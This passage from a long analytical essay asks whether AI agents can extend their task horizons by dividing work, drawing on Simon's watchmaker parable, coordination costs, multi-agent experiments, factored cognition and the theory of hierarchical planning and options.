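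Suppose there is a 1% chance that the phone rings while either man is adding a part. Simon compares their working times by multiplying three ratios:

- Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), while Tempus completes one. This favours Tempus by a factor of 111.
- An interruption costs Tempus the work of about 100 parts on average and costs Hora about 5, which favours Hora by a factor of 20.
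- Tempus adds 1,000 parts without a call (0.99^1000) in about 44 attempts per million, by Simon's figure. Hora adds ten parts without a call (0.99^10) in about nine attempts out of ten. Tempus therefore needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes.

The result is 20 × 20,000 / 111, or about 3,600, which Simon rounds to 4,000.

This is about twice too high, because it charges Hora only five parts' work for every attempt. Nine in ten of his attempts succeed, and those take ten parts' work. The exact calculation uses the expected number of steps needed to add n parts in a row when each step has a probability p of interruption:

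((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p

With p at 1%, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps for his 1,000 parts. Hora needs 10.6 steps for each assembly and about 1,170 for all 111, so Tempus needs nearly 2,000 times as many. If a step takes a minute, Hora makes a watch in just under 20 hours, while Tempus takes about 19 years of full-time work.

The gap depends heavily on the size of the watch:

| Parts in the watch | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora |
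|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 173 | 116 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 million | 1,170 |
| 10,000 | about 4 × 10^45 | 11,700 |

Tempus's costs rise exponentially with the number of parts. Hora's rise roughly in proportion to it, at no more than 1.2 steps per part.

Hierarchy saves much less work when interruptions are rare. If the chance of interruption per part were 0.1%, Tempus would need about 1,720 steps for a 1,000-part watch and Hora about 1,120. By the same reasoning, an agent gains little from dividing tasks it could nearly always finish in one go, and a great deal from dividing tasks several times longer than it can manage in one go.

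Hora's task horizon is unbounded, because he can expect to finish a watch of any size in about a fifth more steps than it has parts. He gains this ability all at once, when he starts building in subassemblies, so the parable better supports a sudden jump in horizons than doubling times that gradually get shorter.

### What Hora can rely on

Hora knows when he has lost an assembly because it falls apart in front of him. Suppose instead that each interruption left a hidden fault, and that one fault was enough to stop the watch. Hora makes 1,110 joins per watch, ten for each of his 111 assemblies, so only about 14 of his watches in a million would work. Tempus makes fewer joins, so over 40 in a million of his would work. Most real work falls between the cases of visible and hidden faults, since tests catch some faults and miss others.

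Hora's finished subassemblies also stay intact until he needs them. If every interruption broke all the finished subassemblies in the assembly he was working on, a watch would still take him only about 1,300 steps instead of 1,170. But if each interruption also destroyed everything on his shelves, he would be no better off than Tempus. Something similar happens in software when a customer changes a requirement and components that passed their tests last month are now wrong.

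In Simon's story, joining ten large subassemblies is no harder than joining ten cogs, because both take ten steps with the same chance of interruption. Simon in effect assumes premise 4, that the same skill works at every scale.

The calculation also assumes that Hora already knows how to divide a watch, since it leaves out the time he spent designing it. Finding a good division can be hard. Meyer and Wessell (2010), in *Stochastic Data Clustering*, measure how separate two groups are by the share of all interaction that crosses between them, which is 2% for the two rooms above. They note that finding the split with the smallest share is feasible only for very small problems. They also set no threshold below which a system counts as nearly uncoupled, so we can use the measure to compare how well two projects divide, but hardly to decide whether either is nearly uncoupled.

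Even completely independent parts cannot always be worked on separately. Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. The dials are equally independent in both cases, but only the click lets the burglar finish one before starting the next. Simon thought that recognisable progress plays the same role in problem solving generally as stable subassemblies do in Hora's work.

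### Clean handoffs, parallel work and long work

A task can divide well even if its parts must be done one after another. When a foreign novel is published, a translator gives the finished translation to an editor, who then gives the edited text to a typesetter. The editor and typesetter each need only the text from the person before them, but they can't start until they get it. Simon's example of a chain is nylon, a long string of identical molecules. He treats it as a limiting case of hierarchy because a chain of any length is fairly stable.

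Because horizons are measured in working time, dividing a task at clean handoffs like these helps an agent whether it does the parts alone in sequence or gives them to copies of itself.

Parallel work does matter for speed. When Simon applied the parable to evolution, he concluded, with "more illustrative than literal intent", that the time to assemble a system of n elements is proportional to the number of levels, log_s n, where s is the number of parts per assembly. Going from 1,000 elements to a million would then only double the time. That makes sense if many molecules combine at the same time, but a lone watchmaker has to make all the subassemblies himself, so his time grows with the number of parts.

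A longer task doesn't necessarily have weaker links between its parts. In a school timetable, moving one maths lesson may double-book a teacher, whose other class then has to move, which may leave a third class without a room. A school three times as large takes far longer to timetable, but teachers and rooms still connect nearly every class with every other, so the matrix of interactions is bigger and has no more blocks than before.

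### Whether paid work has weak links

Simon wrote that nearly decomposable matrices describe "vanishingly few systems out of all those that are thinkable". But he argued that such systems are common in nature because complex things form much faster when they have stable intermediate stages, so most of the ones we find had them.

Organisations face a similar pressure. Simon points out that people can hold only one conversation at a time, and that most employees deal with only a few superiors, subordinates and associates. He compares the boundaries between departments to the walls between rooms. A large firm would barely function if everyone had to coordinate with everyone else, so the firms that survive have probably divided their work into parts.

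That is a good reason to expect weak links between departments, but a much weaker reason to expect them within the work of one person or a small team, because managers may have drawn the boundaries around the work that was hard to divide. Agents with horizons of hours or days still work mostly within those boundaries.

Simon also mentions exceptions. The price of most goods depends mainly on a few other prices, but consumer spending is strongly linked to nearly every industry. He says the formal hierarchy of an organisation "exists only on paper", and real employees have many other connections. He adds that more senior executives are generally believed to plan further ahead. If so, dividing a company's work into short jobs still leaves a few people with very long ones, and a hierarchy of agents might also need a few agents to do very long tasks.

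A further difficulty is that the task of making a thing may be less decomposable than the thing itself. Simon distinguishes a blueprint, which describes a finished thing, from a recipe, which describes how to make it, and he sees problem solving as the search for a recipe that will produce what the blueprint shows. Much of his evidence for near-decomposability concerns existing things, such as molecules, organisms and firms. A finished program may have tidy modules even though its programmers rewrote all of them several times before they found the right boundaries. Its structure is then a poor guide to how well they could have divided the work at the start.

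Plans have a related weakness. Simon notes that an outline can show how the major parts relate and the details within each part, but not how a detail of one part relates to a detail of another, so people tend to lose these relations. The time-zone mismatch in the dental practice's booking system was a problem of this kind.

Later researchers have found many uses for Simon's idea. Levin, in *The Architect of Complexity*, calls the 1962 paper a must-read for its treatment of complexity, hierarchy, modularity and near-decomposability. Meyer and Wessell list applications to ecology, computer queues, the organisation of the brain and urban design. But researchers tend to apply the theory where they already see clusters, so we can't infer from a long list of uses how common clusters are. Simon was aware of this problem and left open how far the world really is hierarchical and how far it only appears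 so because we can't understand the rest.

Others have been more doubtful. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, recalls that hierarchy "came under pressure" when people began applying complexity theory to social systems and organisations, the cases closest to paid work. Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, tested the mathematical condition for near-decomposability on models of evolution. Quite a wide range of models satisfy it when genomes change only by mutation, one position at a time, and the mutation rate is low enough. It seems difficult to satisfy under recombination, which mixes the genomes of two parents. So whether a system is nearly decomposable can depend on what is happening to it as well as on how it is built. Similarly, a programmer can often fix a bug in one software module without opening the others, but replacing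 the database they all use may mean changing every module.

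## Tasks that resist decomposition and the cost of coordination

Every other part of a program depends on a shared database. In some tasks, nearly every part depends on every other part in this way, so premise 1 fails. But tasks are hard to divide for several reasons, and a better agent could overcome some of them.

### Four kinds of work that are hard to divide

Cotra gave debugging as an example of work that is hard to divide. Suppose an online shop occasionally charges a customer twice. A programmer finds that the double charges happen only on phones, suspects the payment button, rules it out, and then notices that each one follows a dropped connection.

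A better agent could still hand over a long search for a bug halfway through, since the findings so far fit into a few lines. A successor who reads them can carry on, so good notes can turn one long search into a chain of shorter ones. But nobody can plan the whole chain in advance, because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

In other projects, people learn how to divide the work only after doing much of it. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) gives the example of Intel's Itanium processor. The team of up to 500 people split into groups, and each group designed one module without knowing how the modules would fit together. When an engineer first laid them out on a single plan in mid-1996, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. Intel solved this by switching to a new manufacturing process, which delayed the chip by a few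 months. The engineers then tried to speed up slow signals and found that changing one module could disrupt the work of several hundred people.

Better designers would have foreseen some of this. There is probably no general recipe, though, because designing large interacting systems is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. But agents only need a workable division, not the best one. They could also build a rough version of the whole system, see where the parts interfere, then throw it away and divide the work again. Intel could hardly do this on a project estimated to cost $5 billion. It is more practical in software, but building the rough version may itself be a long task.

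Hard conjectures are different because no agent, however good, could divide the search for the crucial idea into parts that are sure to add up to it. A mathematician may spend a year on one before finding that idea. The finished proof divides into lemmas that different people can check, but nobody could have assigned them beforehand, because nobody knew which ones the proof would need.

Many people can try different ideas at once, which helps if each has even a small independent chance of success. But if someone has to spend most of a year on the problem before the idea comes to them, a hundred people working for a month each are unlikely to find it. An agent might solve the conjecture in an afternoon, but this would lengthen its horizon because it can do the whole task, not because it is good at dividing tasks.

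Finally, some work requires understanding the whole. Suppose a contract has 200 clauses, and a definition in clause 4 changes who pays for damage under clause 170. If ten lawyers each check 20 clauses for contradictions, they will miss most of the contradictions, because the same lawyer reads both clauses in only 1,900 of the 19,900 possible pairs. An agent could instead compare every pair in 19,900 short checks. Few clients would pay people to do that, but using agents may be affordable.

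Some contradictions only appear when three clauses are read together, and there are 1.3 million combinations of three. Somebody also has to judge whether the contract as a whole gives the client what she wanted. A better agent can write fuller summaries or keep more of the contract in view, but keeping more in view again means doing more of the task whole.

### Why coordination costs grow

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's operating system for the System/360 computers, gave the classic account of coordination costs in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If each of n workers has to coordinate with each of the others, the number of links between them is

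n(n − 1) / 2

Five people have 10 links, ten have 45 and fifty have 1,225.

Suppose each member of a team works 40 hours a week and spends one hour of that coordinating with each colleague. In a team of ten, each member has 31 hours left, so the team does 310 hours of actual work. A team of 20 does 420 hours, but a team of 30 does only 330, and a team of 41 spends all its time coordinating.

Hierarchy reduces the number of coordination links. A hundred people who all coordinate with each other have 4,950 links. If they form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders coordinate across teams, they need 495. This works only if the teams interact weakly enough for one leader per team to handle the coordination between them, a condition Simon called near-decomposability.

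A single agent working through the parts one by one still has to make them fit together, even though it has no other agents to communicate with. Wherever two parts interact, someone has to specify an interface, an agreed description of what each part provides and expects. In the dental practice's booking system, the interface between the calendar and the reminder service should have stated the time zone.

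The number of interfaces between pieces can grow much faster than the project. Suppose an agent divides everything into eight-hour pieces, 1% of all pairs of pieces interact, and each of those pairs needs an interface that takes an hour to specify. An 800-hour project has 100 pieces and about 50 interfaces, so specifying them adds about 6% to the work. An 8,000-hour project has 1,000 pieces and about 5,000 interfaces, which add about 62%. If each piece instead interacts with the same number of others however large the project is, the added share stays constant. Coordination work therefore doesn't always rule out an unbounded horizon, but it does if each piece interacts with more and more others as projects grow.

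### Dividing too finely

An agent can avoid some interfaces by choosing larger pieces, if it can complete them. Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated what happens when designers choose pieces of the wrong size.

The model represents a design as 30 yes-or-no decisions. Each decision contributes between 0 and 1 to the quality of the design, depending on its own setting and the settings of several others. Overall performance is the average contribution, so a random design scores about 0.5. The decisions form five blocks of six, with strong links within each block and a few weak ones between blocks. The designers, who don't know this structure, divide the decisions into groups of equal size and give each group to a team. In every round, each team considers changing one randomly chosen decision and makes the change if it improves its own group's performance.

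After 100 rounds, designs with the correct five groups averaged 0.680 over 100 runs, while a single team making all 30 decisions reached 0.663. The single team was slower because it could try only one change per round, but it reached 0.685 by round 1,000. Thirty teams with one decision each kept cycling between about 0.565 and 0.575, because each team made changes that helped its own part and harmed others, and the other teams then reacted.

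Small errors in grouping the decisions did little harm. Six groups of five decisions split every true block but did not perform significantly worse than the correct division, while ten groups did. When the error was large, having too many groups hurt performance more than having too few, even when firms could also copy successful modules from each other. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who don't know the true structure should lean towards larger modules.

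The teams in this model never talk, and no manager reverses a change that harms the whole system. An agent that tested the entire system after every change could stop the cycling, but it would work more slowly.

An agent with a short horizon has to divide a project into small pieces, which makes coordination harder. Suppose the project's natural modules take 200 hours each. An agent that can only do 80-hour pieces has to cut through the strong links inside each module, while an agent with a 200-hour horizon can leave the modules whole. Coordination would become much easier somewhere between those two horizons. If many projects had natural modules of about this size, horizons would rise unusually fast as agents reached it. This would be a one-off gain unless the modules also combined easily into larger ones.

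### Measuring tasks by team time

If large projects divide well, the time one person would need is a poor guide to how hard they are. Cotra reports that a colleague at METR proposed using the calendar time a large team would need instead. Suppose a project would take one person a year but 20 people only a month. It is a one-year task in serial human labour, which METR currently uses to measure horizons, but would be a one-month task in team time. A conjecture that takes a year to settle however many people work on it would still be a one-year task.

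The proposal would make little difference to METR's earlier results, because solo time and team time are very similar for tasks between one second and about 20 hours. The two could diverge quickly for longer tasks. In March 2026 Cotra wrote that, if her colleague is right, horizons in solo time should start growing superexponentially at about that point.

A made-up example shows how this could happen:

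| Month | Horizon in team time | How many times faster the team is | Horizon in solo time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 hours | 1 | 20 hours |
| 4 | 40 hours | 1.5 | 60 hours |
| 8 | 80 hours | 3 | 240 hours |
| 12 | 160 hours | 8 | 1,280 hours |

The horizon doubles every four months throughout when measured in team time, but in solo time its doubling time falls from 2.5 months to 2 and then to 1.7. On this account, superexponential growth in METR's measure would reflect the way large projects divide, while agents improved at a steady rate on tasks of a given intrinsic difficulty.

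For growth to be superexponential, the team's advantage has to rise by a larger factor at each step. If it doubled every time, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, the solo horizon would double every two months throughout, which is faster growth but still exponential.

Team time also has a weakness, because dividing a task shortens it only when people can do the parts in parallel. A team can't do much to speed up the foreign novel, which passes from translator to editor to typesetter, but an agent could easily do these jobs one after another. Team time would therefore make the novel look harder to divide than it is. METR would also have to estimate most team times, since hiring large teams to repeat month-long projects would be very expensive.

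### Experiments with teams of agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with small teams on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams the agents worked independently and pooled their results, while in others they talked to each other, took instructions from an orchestrating agent, or did both. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. Teams had the same tools and total computing budget as single agents, so the computation they used for discussion left less for the task itself.

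The results varied enormously. The last two columns of the table give the change in success rate relative to the single agent:

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing reported software problems | 52% | −2% | −15% |
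| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On the remaining set, which consists of command-line tasks, independent agents did 2% better than a single agent, while teams with an orchestrator did 19% worse.

In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three steps, which are looking up the recipe, putting six blocks in place and crafting. The team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

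The Minecraft result is a reason not to divide work needlessly, but it is weak evidence about months of work that is hard to divide. Recognising which tasks divide well may not be easy. The researchers scored each task set for complexity, partly by how much its steps depend on each other, and financial analysis and Minecraft scored almost the same, at 0.41 and 0.42. They explained the difference in results by examining what the agents had done. However, their full statistical model, which includes measurements of how teams coordinate, correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the combinations they had held back to test it.

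Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This is partly because there is less room for improvement, and it fits the parable of the watchmakers, in which dividing the work helps little when interruptions are rare. Forecasts depend more on tasks far beyond the reach of a single agent, which this experiment hardly covers. As models became more capable, success rose roughly in a straight line with a general capability score rather than accelerating, though a success rate on fixed tasks can rise steadily while horizons follow a different trend.

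Teams of agents have struggled with programming tasks even when the pieces look separate. *CooperBench* (2026) has over 600 tasks in which two agents add different features to the same software. Each feature can be written independently, but the two may conflict if the agents don't coordinate. On average, pairs of agents succeeded 30% less often than one agent working on both features.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) helps explain why. On contradictory pairs of requirements, a single agent that saw both succeeded 98% of the time. Two agents working in parallel, each knowing only its own requirement, succeeded 38% of the time, even though they could run the correct tests. Having the second agent start from the first agent's finished code recovered much of the loss for about the same number of tokens (the fragments of text that models process).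 Letting the agents take further turns used nearly twice as many tokens as a single agent and did not improve the results.

Much of the damage therefore came from agents working simultaneously. The paper argues that taking turns is impractical when hundreds or thousands of developers run agents on the same code. That matters a great deal to a company that needs the work done quickly, but less for task horizons, which don't depend on an agent's speed.

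Larger teams eventually run into the coordination overhead Brooks described. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents developing applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination outweighed the savings, and both the tokens per agent and the total rose. A team of eight can still use more tokens in total than one agent working alone.

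### Ten minutes at a time

Researchers were testing how far people can divide work without shared context well before language models could act as agents. Ought (2018), a nonprofit research organisation, wanted to break hard questions into small pieces that need almost no context, so that people who didn't know the overall question could supervise them, an approach known as factored cognition. Ought ran about 100 participant-hours of experiments, split evenly between an app for dividing questions into sub-questions and a relay in which people took turns in one shared workspace.

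In the relay, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming puzzles that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each player had ten minutes with the notes and code, then passed them to someone who had never seen the problem. They started 40 puzzles and spent 48 hours on them in total, but solved only four. One chain reached 41 players without anyone finding a one-line bug.

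Players made the most progress when a predecessor had left them a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some opened ten pages of notes and spent their whole turn reading them. Most players were new to this way of working and the organisers had spread them thinly over the puzzles, so practice might have improved the results considerably.

Much of the difficulty came from the ten-minute limit. If every worker has a turn of length T and needs r of that time to read up on the project, the total labour increases by a factor of

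T / (T − r)

If eight minutes of every ten-minute turn go to reading, the work takes five times as much labour as it would without the reading. It takes a third more when turns last eight hours and reading takes two of them. If reading takes the entire turn, the project makes no progress.

### What cheap and patient agents can change

Cotra responds to worries about coordination by arguing that agents can document far more than people would, because their labour is cheap and they can do repetitive work that people would avoid. If an agent's labour costs a twentieth as much as a person's, a project that needs ten times the labour still costs half as much as it would with people. Agents can write a specification for every interface, update it after every change and make thousands of tedious comparisons.

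Nobody can document an interaction they haven't noticed, as happened on the Itanium project before mid-1996. Other agents also have to read the documentation, and longer notes take up more of each turn.

In a 2026 discussion with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, a commenter suggested measuring a task by the shortest turn each person could take if an unlimited supply of people were to complete it. The commenter thought that large software projects with clear tests might then have horizons of a few days or a week instead of months, because newcomers could keep making small improvements. Dividing the work might slow such projects only modestly, even with fairly short turns. Factored cognition, by contrast, uses much shorter turns on tasks that are harder to divide.

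Greenblatt broadly agreed, but wanted to cap the total labour at about 100 times the normal amount, since almost any method looks good if labour is unlimited. He added that agents already absorb complicated written information far better than people do, and may become especially good at working in small pieces. An agent that could replace people working in one-week turns might greatly speed up AI research, whereas one with an ordinary one-week horizon would matter much less. He was unsure how much agents could achieve this way on the tasks that matter most.

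How long a project agents can complete depends heavily on how fast reading time grows with project length. Suppose a newcomer needs two hours to read up on a 100-hour project, four hours for a 1,000-hour project and eight hours for a 10,000-hour project. On the 1,000-hour project, agents with eight-hour turns would spend half of each turn reading, so they would need twice the normal labour. On the 10,000-hour project, they would spend the whole turn reading and make no progress. With 16-hour turns, they would reach that limit at 100,000 hours. Each doubling of turn length makes the limit ten times longer, so if turn length grew exponentially, the maximum project length would also grow exponentially, at a faster but constant rate.

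If the reading time instead levelled off at six hours, agents with eight-hour turns would have two hours left in each turn for work. They could keep contributing to projects of any size, though with four times the normal labour. Their horizon could then become unbounded, provided the notes were accurate and the parts fitted together. Simon's weak links are a reason to hope that reading time would level off, since a worker who needs only a summary of the other parts has less to read.

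## What theory proves about planning in larger steps

An agent needs a plan before good notes can help it carry on with one. Premise 2 is that an agent can work out how to divide a task with less work than doing the task would take. Computer scientists have studied this for decades by treating planning as a search through possible sequences of actions. They have proved that a good division can greatly reduce the amount of searching, but that finding the best division can be harder than solving the task without one.

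### How subgoals shorten a search

Suppose a robot can take any of ten actions at each step, and only one sequence of 12 actions does what its owner wants. Trying all 10^12 sequences takes more than 11 days at a million per second. If the owner tells the robot which situation to aim for after four steps and after eight, it can search for three four-action sequences one after another. Each search covers 10^4 sequences, so the total is 3 × 10^4, and the robot finishes in 0.03 seconds.

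Most of the savings here come from the owner's hint. Without it, the robot would have to guess pairs of subgoals and try up to 30,000 sequences for each pair. This would still be faster than the undivided search if there were fewer than about 33 million possible pairs. But four steps can lead to as many as 10^4 situations and eight steps to 10^8, so there may be 10^12 pairs. Guessing could therefore take far longer than searching without subgoals.

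Planning programs often get their subgoals from abstraction. They leave out some details, solve the simplified problem, and use the steps of that solution as subgoals for the full problem. *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) describes a robot that moves boxes between rooms. The robot can first plan its route as if every door were open, then add steps for opening the closed ones.

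Richard Korf in 1987 and Knoblock (1991), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, showed that abstraction can reduce the cost of search from exponential to linear in the length of the plan. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, give a short derivation. Suppose the full plan has n steps with b possible actions at each, so that an undivided search covers b^n sequences. The program first finds an abstract plan of k steps and then fills in k gaps, each of which also takes k steps. The full plan has k × k steps, so k is √n, and the total search is

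b^k + k · b^k = (√n + 1) · b^√n

With ten actions and 64 steps, this comes to 900 million sequences instead of 10^64.

More levels save even more. The program can find the abstract plan by filling in a still more abstract one, and so on up to a plan of only k steps. If every plan is k times as long as the one above it, the total is

(1 + k + k² + … + n/k) · b^k = (n − 1) / (k − 1) · b^k

The exponent no longer depends on n. When k is 2, finding a 64-step plan takes 63 searches of 100 sequences each, or 6,300 sequences in total. A 128-step plan takes 12,700, so doubling the plan's length roughly doubles the search.

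Knoblock's result depends on several assumptions. The number of levels has to increase with the length of the plan, and the gaps have to be equally long. The finished plan can't be much longer than the best plan the program would have found without abstraction. Most importantly, the program must be able to fill in each gap without going back to change another gap or the abstract plan.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle meets all of these conditions. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A program can first plan for the largest disk alone, then add the other disks back one at a time, from largest to smallest. When Montgomery and Durfee tested this, computing time rose exponentially without abstraction and linearly with it. If many agents filled in the gaps in parallel, the elapsed time rose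 only with the logarithm of the plan's length. The total work still rose linearly, and was somewhat greater than for one agent because the agents had to exchange messages.

The researchers also tested delivery robots that had to avoid colliding. The robots negotiated within teams, and team leaders negotiated with each other. This setup breaks many of the assumptions, but abstraction still helped. When the researchers relaxed the assumptions further, abstraction added overhead without helping.

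A language model usually has a good idea of what to do next, which is like having far fewer than ten actions to choose from. Suppose its knowledge reduces b to 1.1. Then it has to consider about three sequences for a 12-step plan, 14,000 for a 100-step plan, and 190 million for a 200-step plan. If it could divide the 200 steps correctly into ten parts of 20, it would need to consider only about 70. Knowledge keeps the search small for short plans, so an agent may have little use for subgoals until its tasks become long.

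### Plans that fail in the details

In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang studied how the amount of search changes when an abstract plan can fail once the planner fills in the details. For example, a couple planning a wedding might decide on a hall, a caterer and a band before thinking about dates. If they book the hall for a Saturday in June and then discover that no suitable caterer is free that day, they have to go back and change the plan.

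A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever a problem has a solution, a planner can fill in the details of any abstract plan for it. Earlier analyses assumed this property, but Bacchus and Yang note that real hierarchies often lack it. They also note that in experiments, abstraction sometimes made planners slower when most abstract plans could not be filled in.

In their model, every abstract plan has B possible versions at the next level of detail. A planner can refine any given plan successfully with probability p, and otherwise has to return to an earlier choice. If each level makes the plan k times longer, a plan of length n has log_k n levels. The model then gives these costs:

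| Chance p of refining a plan | How the cost grows with length n |
|---|---|
| 1 | in proportion to n |
| between 1/B and 1 | in proportion to n × (pB)^(levels − 1) |
| exactly 1/B | in proportion to n × levels |
| below 1/B | in proportion to n |

Planning takes the most work at intermediate values of p. If p is very low, bad plans fail almost immediately and waste little work. If p is close to 1, the planner rarely picks a bad plan. In between, it meets many bad plans and may work on them for a long time before they fail. Bacchus and Yang found that the region below 1/B, where planning is easy, has little practical use because B is usually large. With 20 versions of each plan, p would have to be below 5%.

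Suppose p is 50%, B is 20 and k is 10. Each extra level makes the plan ten times longer, and pB is also 10, so the amount of search rises a hundredfold. Search therefore grows with the square of the plan's length, which is much faster than linear growth but far slower than the exponential growth of undivided search.

If plans fail independently, even this is too pessimistic. A plan that passes its first refinement has 20 successors, and the chance that all of them fail at their own refinement is about one in a million. Hopeless plans would therefore nearly always fail at their first refinement, but the formula assumes that half of them pass and that the planner then has to search everything below them.

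This fits better when failures have a common cause. For example, a company might build an app around a database that can't handle the expected traffic. The designs for the pages, accounts and payments may all look fine until a load test at the end shows that none of them will work with that database. Redesigning the pages doesn't help, because the mistake was the choice of database, several levels up in the plan.

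Bacchus and Yang also found that planning usually takes less computation when the chance of success rises from one level to the next, because the planner spends less time on plans that fail late. The company would have done better to test the database first. But choosing this order requires knowing in advance which early decision is most likely to cause trouble.

Search grows exponentially again when gaps interact. If a planner has b possible actions at each step and must solve r gaps of k steps together, it must search b^(rk) sequences. With ten actions and gaps of four steps, two separate gaps take 20,000 sequences, while two interacting gaps take 100 million. Search therefore grows linearly with the number of gaps only if the links between them are weak, as premise 1 assumes.

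### When a hierarchy makes things worse

Designers originally built most abstraction hierarchies by hand, which Knoblock called "largely a black art". His program, ALPINE, builds them automatically in a few seconds or less. It puts details on different levels so that filling in the lower ones never undoes what a higher level achieved. It also adapts the hierarchy to the problem. For example, doors are a detail when a robot only has to move boxes, but not when it has to close a particular door. In several test domains, including robot planning and machine-shop scheduling, ALPINE's hierarchies led to shorter plans and much less search.

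ALPINE doesn't guarantee that a planner can fill in every abstract plan. In *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning*, Bäckström and Jonsson cite their 1995 proof that Knoblock's method can produce plans exponentially longer than the best ones. They conclude that few abstraction methods, if any, come with guarantees, and that only careful analysis of the kind of problem can show whether abstraction will help.

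Waste multiplies from level to level. If every level used twice as many steps as necessary to fill in the one above, a plan with ten levels would be about a thousand times too long. Even if finding the plan took little computation, the agents would still have to carry out all the extra steps.

These worst cases may not be typical of hierarchies, but they show that fast planning isn't enough for premise 2. An agent can quickly find a way to divide a task and still have far more work to do than if it had left the task whole.

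### Options that last many steps

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced options, which let reinforcement learning agents choose courses of action lasting many steps as well as single actions. An option has three parts: the situations in which the agent may start it, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a rule for when it stops.

Their example of an option is opening a door. The agent can start this option only where there is a door. The option's policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option ends when the door is open. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so the agent can choose between turning left and going to lunch just as it would between two single actions. An option's policy can also select other options, so options can be nested at several levels.

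Long options speed up planning because each calculation covers more future steps. Value iteration, a standard planning method, estimates each situation's value, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there. It starts with rough guesses and repeatedly sweeps through every situation, updating its value from the values of the situations that can follow. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward counts for 1% less with each step of delay.

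The same factor limits the error. With single actions, each sweep reduces the largest error to at most 99% of its previous value. About 458 sweeps are enough to cut the error a hundredfold, because 0.99^458 is about 0.01. If every option lasts 20 steps, each sweep reduces the largest error to at most 0.99^20, or about 82%, of its previous value, and 23 sweeps are enough.

In tasks without randomness, the number of sweeps needed to find a route equals the number of options the agent uses to reach its goal (Wan and Sutton, *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning*, 2022). A route of 100 steps takes 100 sweeps with single actions but five with 20-step options.

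An agent with only 20-step options may get close to its goal quickly but be unable to reach it exactly, because it can stop only after a multiple of 20 steps. The agent can also keep its single actions, but then the general guarantee falls back to 99% per sweep.

Mann and Mannor (2014), in *Scaling Up Approximate Value Iteration with Options*, showed that options can still help in this case if the initial guesses are too low, even when the options are not the best courses of action and are available in only a few places. An option that leads to a distant reward immediately raises the value of its starting point. If the guesses are too high, however, single actions keep passing the exaggerated values around, and these shrink by only 1% per sweep. Mann, Mannor and Precup (2015) also attributed faster planning to long options and pessimistic guesses.

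Twenty-step options reduce the number of sweeps by at most a factor of about 20, however long the task is. A larger reduction on longer tasks requires longer options. Adding options also makes each sweep take longer. If the agent adds as many options as it already has single actions, each sweep takes about twice as long, so a twentyfold reduction in total work shrinks to about tenfold.

Options also don't reduce the number of situations in a sweep. Thirty yes-or-no facts can describe about a billion situations, and 60 can describe about a billion billion. A software project has far more than 60 relevant facts, so even one full sweep would be impossible in practice. The agent must also ignore most details, as Knoblock's robot ignored the doors.

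Options can speed up learning as well as planning. In *Exploration–Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (2017), Fruit and Lazaric derived bounds on how much reward an agent loses while it learns, and described simple cases in which it loses far less with options than with single actions. In *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Wen and colleagues proved that an agent can learn efficiently if a task contains many similar subtasks. For example, a robot cleaning a hotel with 200 nearly identical rooms can apply what it learns in one room to the others, but it gains much less if every room is different.

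### The cost of finding good options

All of these results assume the agent already has useful options. In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) proved that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of options that lets value iteration finish within a given number of sweeps. So again, no known method is always fast, even for tasks without randomness.

The proof relies on a problem called set cover. Suppose a health service wants as few ambulance stations as possible while keeping every village within ten minutes of one. Checking that a proposed set of stations reaches every village is easy, but finding the smallest set can take an enormous search. Jinnai and colleagues consider options that work like shortcuts from one situation to another. The agent needs enough shortcuts that every situation is only a few steps from one of them, so choosing them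 can be as hard as choosing the stations.

An agent could settle for a set of options that is nearly as small as possible. For tasks without randomness, Jinnai and colleagues give a method that finds a set larger than the smallest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. For tasks with randomness, they show that no fast method can guarantee much better than returning every candidate option, under standard assumptions about what computers can do. Because their methods take more computation than solving the task directly, Jinnai and colleagues recommend the methods only for judging other ways of choosing options.

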